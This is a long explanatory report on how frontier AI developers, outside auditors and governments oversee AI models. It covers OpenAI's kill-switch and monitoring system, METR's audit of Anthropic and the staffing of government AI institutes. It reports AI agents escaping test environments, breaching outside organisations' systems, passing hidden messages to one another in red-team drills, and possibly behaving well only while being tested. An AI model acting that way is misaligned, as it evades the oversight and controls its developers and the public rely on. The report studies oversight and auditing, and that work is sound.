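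OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A replay is an easy test, because the engineers who built the new system already knew about the incident. Still, even a much slower alert would have given the team time to act before the breach.

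In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described letting a few employees use a model it had trained to work on problems for long periods. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used those failures to write new tests.

In September, OpenAI's monitoring caught a problem quickly, but the company took hours to stop it. On the 20th, a model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether it should have, so it continued until someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

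OpenAI had already announced in August that it expected staff to pause the activity behind a top-priority alert if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A model reaching the live internet seems to be the kind of event this rule was for. If staff had followed it, the run would have ended within about 50 minutes of the breach. OpenAI lacked a shared understanding of who had to stop the run and when, which is harder to create than a better alarm.

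Other companies had similar incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta had also disclosed a testing incident. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the visa incident prompted the White House task force's first action.

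These disclosures can't show which company is safest, because a company that monitors more will usually find more problems. They also reveal little about internal auditors and boards, since incident reports tend to describe only technical faults.

### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI has paused work on its models twice. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also abandoned the model involved, even though the training had been correctly penalising the behaviour, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

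Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access. The agents now practise on stored copies of web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next. In research, OpenAI trusts the model least and relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work and can connect it to the internet, the company's chat system and its code, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model behaving well and on catching it quickly if it doesn't. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the policy, lists leaks of sensitive data and attempts to get round security limits among the main worries at this stage.

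OpenAI's remedy for a run that nobody stops is a system called Control Room, which it announced on 9 November. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and Control Room gives the job an identity number. If a model will act as an agent, the researcher must link the job to an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model asks Control Room whether the number is still valid.
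3. If a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room cancels the number. Within 35 seconds the job can get no more output from any model.

If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every job. The stop still works when the researcher's code is faulty, because the check happens in the software that runs the model.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or monitoring system orders the stop. Control Room would have fixed the automatic stop that failed in September, but not the confusion among the staff. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has released no independent tests of the system, and no figures for how often it has stopped a job or how many stops were false alarms. False alarms matter because people who repeatedly halt colleagues' work for nothing may start to hesitate before ordering a stop.

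The new monitoring also needs a lot of computing power. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to AI reviewers, which can alert people. In August OpenAI put the extra computing power at roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. The company expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. That may be the only way to read so many records, but it risks common-cause failure, because a reviewer that shares much of its training with the model under review may also share its blind spots.

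OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems. Engadget reported that the models found ways to escape the virtual machines meant to isolate them and a hidden way to pass messages to one another. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and added checks for models that try to collaborate. It is much better to find these weaknesses in a drill than in an incident, but they also show that containment was still flawed after the summer's repairs.

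One of OpenAI's safety cases has already failed publicly. Before the September incident, OpenAI had assumed in the safety case that the model couldn't reach the live internet. The assumption was false, but because it was written down, it was clear which part of the argument had failed. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult. The value of requiring a job to be linked to an approved safety case therefore depends on the reviewer's judgment.

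### Who can say no?

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice. A Safety and Security Committee of the board oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2025) stated in an update for that year's Paris AI summit that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied.

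Unlike the Navy's submarine safety office, OpenAI's advisory group can't stop anything by itself and has to persuade either the leadership or the board committee. The committee's power to delay releases doesn't obviously help with a model that escapes during training. In November OpenAI described oversight of all three stages, but said only that the advisory group and the committee "may" be involved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers internal use in only some cases.

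Anthropic has argued that its guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might make a pause like OpenAI's necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's four incidents make that argument less convincing, although they don't prove that a pause would have been the right remedy. The company set up a trust to choose a majority of its board, and the trust's members hold no shares in the company. It also has a Responsible Scaling Officer who looks after its safety policy. In October 2024 it gave that job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was already its chief science officer. Kaplan knows the models very well, but holding both jobs could mean he judges his own work.

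The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires safety-case reviews before the release of models with certain dangerous abilities. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extends the reviews to large-scale use inside Google. This is better than reviewing models only at release, but a small research team could still do a lot with such a model before its use was large enough to require a review.

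Companies' safety policies are similar in outline but differ in detail. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds commitments to test models at stated times, to halt development if dangerous abilities emerge before safeguards are in place, and to have internal and external oversight. A written commitment is weak evidence of what a company does. For example, OpenAI's 30-minute rule was about a month old when the September run went on for two and a half hours.

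### Counting the safety staff

AI companies rarely publish how many people work on safety. Olson roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which usually carries 200 to 400 passengers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's staff working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. In a 2025 survey of the field, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety worldwide, including those at universities and charities.

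These estimates disagree partly because they count different people. Imagine a company with these staff:

| Staff | Full-time equivalents | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Members of teams with "safety" or "alignment" in their name | 150 | 150 |
| 400 other engineers who each spend a fifth of their time on safety | 80 | 230 |
| Security staff, who protect the weights but also the payroll | 250 | 480 |
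| Staff who deal with misuse, from bomb-making to spam | 300 | 780 |

The company could honestly report having 150 or 780 safety staff, depending on whom it counts. Its press office would choose the higher figure, while a critic would choose the lower. Engineers who spend a fifth of their time on safety are the hardest to count, because work such as improving a model's honesty makes it both safer and easier to sell. They may also be the first to drop safety work when a deadline approaches.

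Job titles can also overstate how many people work on safety. At NASA before the Challenger accident, almost none of the chief engineer's staff worked on the Shuttle's reliability. Headcounts also leave out computing power, which matters more at an AI company than at a shipyard. If AI reviewers read most of the records, ten people with a large computing budget may catch more problems than a hundred people without one.

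Even so, Olson's estimate suggests that safety gets a small share of the industry's effort. A few hundred people across several companies would be fewer than the permanent workforce of one typical American nuclear plant. The comparison is crude, because most of the plant's workers run and maintain it rather than check it. Companies could more usefully disclose how many people work mainly on checking models or the controls on them, who decides those people's pay, and whether they can stop a run.

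### Two stricter standards

Two older arguments set a much higher standard than the Accord. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He wrote a list of what a project building human-level AI would need in 2017, and MIRI published it five years later. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, named six qualities:

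- **Trustworthy command.** The people in charge understand the danger and will stop if they have to.
- **Research closure.** The project can keep dangerous discoveries to itself.
- **Strong operational security.** Spies and thieves can't steal the system.
- **Commitment to the common good.** The project is for everyone's benefit, not only its owners'.
- **Alignment mindset.** Staff actively look for ways their safety plan could fail.
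- **Requisite resources.** The project has the people, money and computing power to do the work.

In a related summary from 2017, MIRI added that such a project would need a big enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety, and a good understanding of how its system solves problems. MIRI didn't believe any project at the time met all the conditions, and developers still lack that understanding of their systems.

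The list works badly as a standard for a whole industry. Only one company can have a big lead, so the Accord's six signatories could never all qualify. If several companies are roughly level, they can make time for safety only by agreeing to slow down together. Keeping research closed also conflicts with outside checking, because every auditor who sees a dangerous discovery is another person who might leak it. Total secrecy would leave everyone else relying on the leaders' good character, but a company could instead vet auditors and have them work on its premises.

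Raymond Arnold, who works for the organisation that runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, made a more practical argument in 2023. Many developers plan to scale cautiously by building a somewhat stronger model, studying it, using it to help with safety research, and continuing only if the results are good. Arnold argued that few organisations could carry out this plan, even if it is technically sound. In his view, the company has to be willing to stop when its rivals don't, its leaders and best researchers have to believe in the danger, and safety has to be among its top three or so priorities. He doubted that regulation could create such a culture, and said his own employer would have to change a great deal before anyone should trust it with advanced AI.

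The September incident supports Arnold's argument, since OpenAI had the alarm and the rule but not the habit of stopping. Training alone may not create that habit. One reader discussing Arnold's argument described a laboratory for dangerous viruses where his wife had worked. Staff had to pass an exam after about a month of safety training, yet they put off replacing the filters in their protective suits when an indicator showed they were due. This account is second-hand and concerns one laboratory, but it matches the normalisation of deviance at NASA. OpenAI's two pauses are evidence against Arnold's argument, because they show that a leading company can stop even when stopping puts it at some disadvantage. But both pauses were short and followed embarrassing incidents. Stopping for a year because of a worrying test, while a competitor caught up, would be much harder.

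Some people think both standards set the wrong goal. One reply to Arnold was that a company can have only one top priority, and that a company which chose good organisation would probably never reach the frontier, so less careful companies would build the most capable models. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that humanity might avoid catastrophe without exceptional organisations, given some luck and fairly basic measures such as more accurate feedback in training and decent internal checks.

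Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed a different target in 2024, which they call control. The developer assumes that its model may be working against it, and sets up monitoring and restrictions so that the model would fail even if it tried to cause a catastrophe. This doesn't require staff to understand the model's motives, and the developer can test the safeguards by having people or other models attempt sabotage. Greenblatt and Shlegeris don't expect control to work for systems far more capable than humans. Whether control is enough therefore depends on how capable models become before someone finds a way to align them.

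Control seems the most realistic target for today's companies, and much of what OpenAI built after July resembles it. But Arnold's objection still applies. A company that treats its model as a possible saboteur doesn't need to understand the model as well, but it needs staff who reliably stop the run when the monitor raises an alert.

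## Who can check AI companies from outside?

A few non-profit organisations and government institutes already test frontier models and review some of their developers' safety claims. Most get access only when a company invites them, and the company often decides what evidence they may publish. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by the end of 2026, so it now matters what an auditor should examine, who is qualified and who should pay.

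### From testing a model to auditing a company

A tester might ask a chatbot to write malware to see whether it refuses. The result is useful but applies to one version of one product. Brundage and colleagues propose a broader check they call frontier AI auditing. An independent auditor would use confidential information to find out whether a company's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and the industry's best standards.

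They want audits to cover four kinds of risk. The checks in the last column are illustrations.

| Risk | Example | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | A criminal uses a model to carry out a cyberattack | Whether the company's filters hold up against determined attackers |
| Unintended system behaviour | An agent permanently deletes important files | Whether the company tested the version it released |
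| Information security | A spy steals a model's weights | Who can copy the weights, and whether anyone would notice |
| Emergent social phenomena | A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot | How the company detects and responds to users in distress |

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. They left out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills by relying on AI, because an auditor can't easily trace those to one company's decisions.

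An auditor who tests a company's chatbot and correctly finds that it won't help with cyberattacks could still be badly wrong about the company. The company's staff may be using a stronger model without that restriction. The company may loosen the chatbot's filters the following week, or build the same model into an agent that splits an attack into harmless-looking steps. The model's weights may be stored on a poorly guarded server. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test environment, so an audit of ChatGPT would have missed the problem.

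Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and management as well as its models. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that the company didn't disclose. Interviews and decision records can show who grants exceptions to the safety rules, and how often. At NASA in 1985, an audit of such exceptions might have found the six launch waivers for the Shuttle's damaged seals.

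### Four levels of assurance

An audit can take three weeks or go on for years, so readers need to know which kind they are relying on. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The dates and costs they give for these levels are rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that heavy investment would begin soon.

| Level | Length and access | What it could still miss | Feasible | Cost |
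|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models | Now | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of the model's workings, test logs, computing records, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; deliberate concealment | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
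| AAL-3, high | Several years; weights, training data, any staff member, continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware itself, several independent teams | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

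The levels differ most in how far the auditor has to trust the company. To find out whether a company has secretly trained a powerful model, an AAL-1 auditor asks the company and largely accepts the answer. An AAL-2 auditor compares the answer with a sample of computing records, which might expose a careless omission. An AAL-3 auditor sees enough of the company's computing to notice any large hidden run. An AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company may be faking its records and inspects the chips. Brundage and colleagues envision AAL-4 for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

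"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. Companies that spend billions of dollars on data centres can easily afford these audits. AAL-2 audits of six companies would cost about $6 million at the lowest estimate, and even at $5 million each, six AAL-3 audits would cost $30 million a year.

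Even the higher levels leave a large gap. Brundage and colleagues accept that an AAL-3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the best available methods of making models behave. An auditor might be highly confident that a company ran every test it promised, but the model might have recognised the tests and behaved well only during them.

### Who does this work now?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations dedicated to evaluating frontier AI for safety, including government institutes, employ a few hundred people in total. Most of the private ones are non-profits, and they specialise. Apollo Research looks for deception, SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Transluce studies models' internal workings. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, set up the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. Its first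 standard covers things like what access an evaluator had and whether the company could restrict publication.

Few outside organizations that check AI companies publish figures that allow a comparison of their staff and funding. METR, based in Berkeley, California, is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. It does accept free use of the companies' models. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and also gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office. AVERI, which Miles Brundage founded to promote and study auditing, had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million when it launched in January 2026, Fortune reported. The $13 million was meant to pay for 14 staff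 and two years of operation.

Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of the people recommending more audits would probably carry them out. They know the work well, and their stake in it doesn't make the proposal wrong, but someone with no stake in the market should check their estimates of what audits cost and achieve.

At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access that any customer could buy. Companies sometimes changed a model during an evaluation, which made the earlier results useless, or allowed too few queries for testers to finish. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture and no independent test of a Chinese model before its release.

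Access improved in 2026, at least for METR. For its first Frontier Risk Report, four companies let it test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR gave each company a private report, and the company approved which confidential evidence could appear in public, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, and found holes in it. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

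### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic invited METR to investigate whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. If so, each new model could arrive sooner after the last, leaving less time to check it. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, which comes to a little over half a person-year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what they saw:

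- test scores for unreleased models;
- past improvements in the efficiency of training;
- computing use, headcount and spending on AI agents;
- staff surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own;
- about fifteen interviews with key staff, which excluded the most sensitive topics.

Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did some of the analysis and met with METR often. Accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board similarly rely on manufacturers' engineers, but they can subpoena information the engineers don't offer.

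Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. They saw nothing that would clearly stop progress in the next twelve months, although they had changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times.

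Part of the evidence was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document because METR included unreleased models. This is a good argument for giving auditors confidential access, since, as Mowshowitz notes, someone looking only at public models could still have argued that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump.

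In informal polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait for the computers to run it.

### What the public didn't get to see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say only that a redaction existed and whether a conclusion depended on it. The redacted material included estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny.

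Without that material, readers have to rely mostly on the benchmark analysis, and reasonable changes to its assumptions move the estimated speedup anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. That range runs from Anthropic progressing barely faster than before to making almost three years of its earlier progress every year. METR may have had good reasons for settling near two, but outsiders can't check them.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but it also matches Anthropic's commercial interest, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic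 therefore should not have had the final say on the redactions. Brundage and colleagues propose sending such disputes to arbitration and giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

METR's review had limits besides redaction. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague with no such conflict to review that person's work.

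The assessment doesn't fit neatly into any one AAL. It lasted months and drew on interviews and confidential records, as an AAL-2 audit would. But it addressed only one question and didn't test the models, and Anthropic dropped the computing check, which is the kind AAL-2 calls for. Brundage and colleagues had classed a smaller METR project, the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), as one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR said at the time that its methods would not be reliable if a company tried to game the review.

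The access did let METR catch an important difference between the public and confidential versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. According to Brinsa, METR used numbers in that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build rather than on current ones,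 so METR's influence on the decision is unclear.

In May 2026 METR found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and three months later Anthropic gave it access again. So at least one company has tolerated criticism from an evaluator it could have refused. But readers can't tell from published reviews what an evaluator chose to leave out, and METR itself acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions.

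### Money and access

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by not charging. But donations probably can't fund yearly audits of the whole industry, and the companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire their auditors. That arrangement can fail, as it has in financial auditing. Respected firms approved the accounts of the American energy company Enron and the German payments company Wirecard before both collapsed in scandals. Brundage and colleagues warn about auditors who get most of their income from a few large clients.

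A common safeguard in accounting is to limit a firm's income from any single client, often to 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. A frontier AI auditor that kept to 15 per cent would need at least seven clients, about the number of leading developers in the United States. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting a higher limit or using auditors who also do other work. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.

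An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that payment arrangements affect auditors' honesty. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned their auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the change in payment achieved alone. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a model's honesty. Still, AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could assign their auditors.

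Changing who pays auditors wouldn't give them access, and lack of access is probably the bigger problem. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission. Standard contracts would help by stopping a company from shopping around for lenient terms. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses a request without a good reason, as financial auditors can do by qualifying their opinion. But a company that never agreed to an audit can ignore this, and only a law can require it to open its records.

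Giving auditors more access also raises the risk that a company's secrets will leak. Companies can reduce that risk by vetting auditors, giving them company laptops and having them work on the premises, and they already use similar arrangements in mergers. But these precautions also make auditors slower and more dependent on the company they are auditing.

### People and lawsuits

The strictest rules on independence would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier AI. Many own shares in AI companies, and former employees of private companies often can't sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in a company from leading its audit, but let them help if they disclose the stake. Recent employees could likewise do a narrow technical task for a lead auditor. This seems a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce, though a lead auditor who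 doesn't understand the work may simply sign what the specialist wrote.

Small auditors also have reason to fear lawsuits. Suppose one charges $500,000 to audit a $500 billion company and publishes a critical finding, and the company's market value then falls by 1 per cent. Shareholders lose $5 billion, ten thousand times the fee. Even if the finding was right, defending it in court could bankrupt the auditor. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will therefore turn down the riskiest systems, which most need checking.

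One proposal is a safe harbour, a legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted standards. It would also cover independent researchers, whom companies can currently ban for breaking their terms of use while looking for dangerous flaws. It is difficult to decide how far this protection should extend. If a negligent auditor approves a model and neither the auditor nor the developer has to pay for the resulting harm, the victims bear the cost and nobody has much reason to be careful.

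### Licensing the auditors

Once companies have to buy audits, some will look for the most lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The AI version would be a non-profit so it could pay staff more than the government does, but the government would approve its standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could test an audit's quality by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. Its board would include a significant number of people from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could share the power to appoint and remove members.

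The accounting board's record suggests that such a body is needed but won't make audits reliable by itself. The board had a budget of about $400 million in 2025. In its 2023 inspections, more than twenty years after it was created, it found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits it examined. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because the board picks many of the audits it inspects for looking risky. Without the inspections, though, investors would not have known about the problem.

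In the United States, the draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposes a similar arrangement. A federal office would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to audit AI models. Frontier companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Most Democrats opposed the bill's limits on state AI laws, which left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

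There are reasons to let companies reject an auditor's advice. Auditors make mistakes, and an auditor with the power to order design changes would later have to judge changes it had ordered. But a company should at least have to respond publicly to the advice, as the Transportation Department must when the National Transportation Safety Board makes a recommendation, and a regulator should be able to act if the response is poor.

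Some proposals would protect companies from lawsuits if they pass an audit. This would persuade more companies to take part, but it would also make a lenient auditor extremely valuable to them. Brundage and colleagues say that giving broad legal protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

### Could the companies police one another?

An industry body would need less help from Congress, and its reviewers would already understand the technology. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied how such bodies improved safety in aviation and nuclear power, and drew four lessons from each. They argue that AI firms could use their expertise in a similar way through groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers set up. Two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators,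 so they evidently don't expect industry to do this alone.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, formed in the late 1990s, brings together airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to make American aviation safer. They study accidents and flight data, agree on the most common causes of death, and choose the measures likely to save the most lives. One early priority was equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Members adopt most measures voluntarily, but the FAA can make one compulsory, as it did with that equipment. The team aimed to cut the risk of death on American airliners by 80 per cent in ten years, and it estimates that the risk fell by 83 per cent. Newer aircraft and better training also reduced accidents in those years, so the team's work doesn't account for the whole fall.

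Like the nuclear industry's peer-review body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the team has the backing of a regulator with real power and members who believe that one company's accident would hurt them all. When the two bodies began, their members also had little to lose by sharing what they knew. An airline that explains how its pilots nearly hit a mountain doesn't help a rival sell tickets. Most American power companies in 1979 were local monopolies, so they weren't competing for customers.

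AI companies have some of the same fear of a shared disaster, since a catastrophe at one could bring harsh rules for the rest. But their customers can switch to a competitor in an afternoon, so a moderately bad incident at one company may benefit another. The information a reviewer most needs is also often the information that would help a rival most. If Anthropic is right that the evidence it redacted would help competitors go faster, then engineers from OpenAI or Google in particular should not be reading it.

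AI companies could still check each other where this doesn't expose their secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, which required access to the models but not to the methods used to build them. Companies could also share incident reports, ways of breaking out of test environments, and tests that their models have learned to recognise. Answering questions about unreleased models and the pace of research requires outsiders who don't build AI.

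Congress could give the companies a stronger reason to watch one another by creating a shared liability pool, like the one nuclear operators have under the Price-Anderson Act. Google would then lose money when OpenAI was careless. Contributions would be hard to set without a record of past losses, and developers in China would be outside the pool.

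## How large are government AI overseers, and how large would they need to be?

The main Western government bodies that check frontier AI are the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office. Together, they have about 200 people doing this work, counting only technical staff in Britain and only the two enforcement units in Brussels. The British and American bodies test models and give advice but can't make a company do anything. The EU office can demand documents, order changes and fine companies, although it has had these powers only since 2 August 2026.

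| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | 20 to 30 | About 125 to 145, including 71 in the two enforcement units |
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Legal power over companies | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines |
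| Access to models | By agreement, before release | By voluntary agreement | Can demand it, including source code |

### Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Besides its £66 million a year, it says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Its leaders also have close ties to the rest of government. The interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI.

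*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) estimates that CAISI has 20 to 30 full-time staff. The paper comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it is still better known as CAISI.

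Published comparisons of the two budgets differ. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts it at about eight times. Both are roughly right. The British institute's £66 million is a little under $90 million. Transformer compares that with $15 million, which includes half of a two-year government loan of $10 million, whereas the Associated Press counts only the $10 million that CAISI gets each year. Mahmood gives a wider gap, $30 million against more than $330 million, but those figures are total commitments over several years.

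The British institute's extra money seems to produce results. Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models, list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported some findings privately, so these documents aren't a complete measure of its work. It has talented people, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI.

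### Which number is right for Brussels?

Reports of the EU AI Office's size in 2026 range from 35 people to 145, mostly because they count different parts of it.

| When in 2026 | Whole office | Unit for the most advanced models | That unit plus the compliance unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | More than 140 | More than 40 | |
| Late July and August | About 145 | 35 to 37 | 71 |
| October | About 125 | | |

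Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the spring figures in reply to a member of the European Parliament, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She added that most people in the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Just before enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit's staff at 36. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting, gave 37 and described the unit as one of six in the office.

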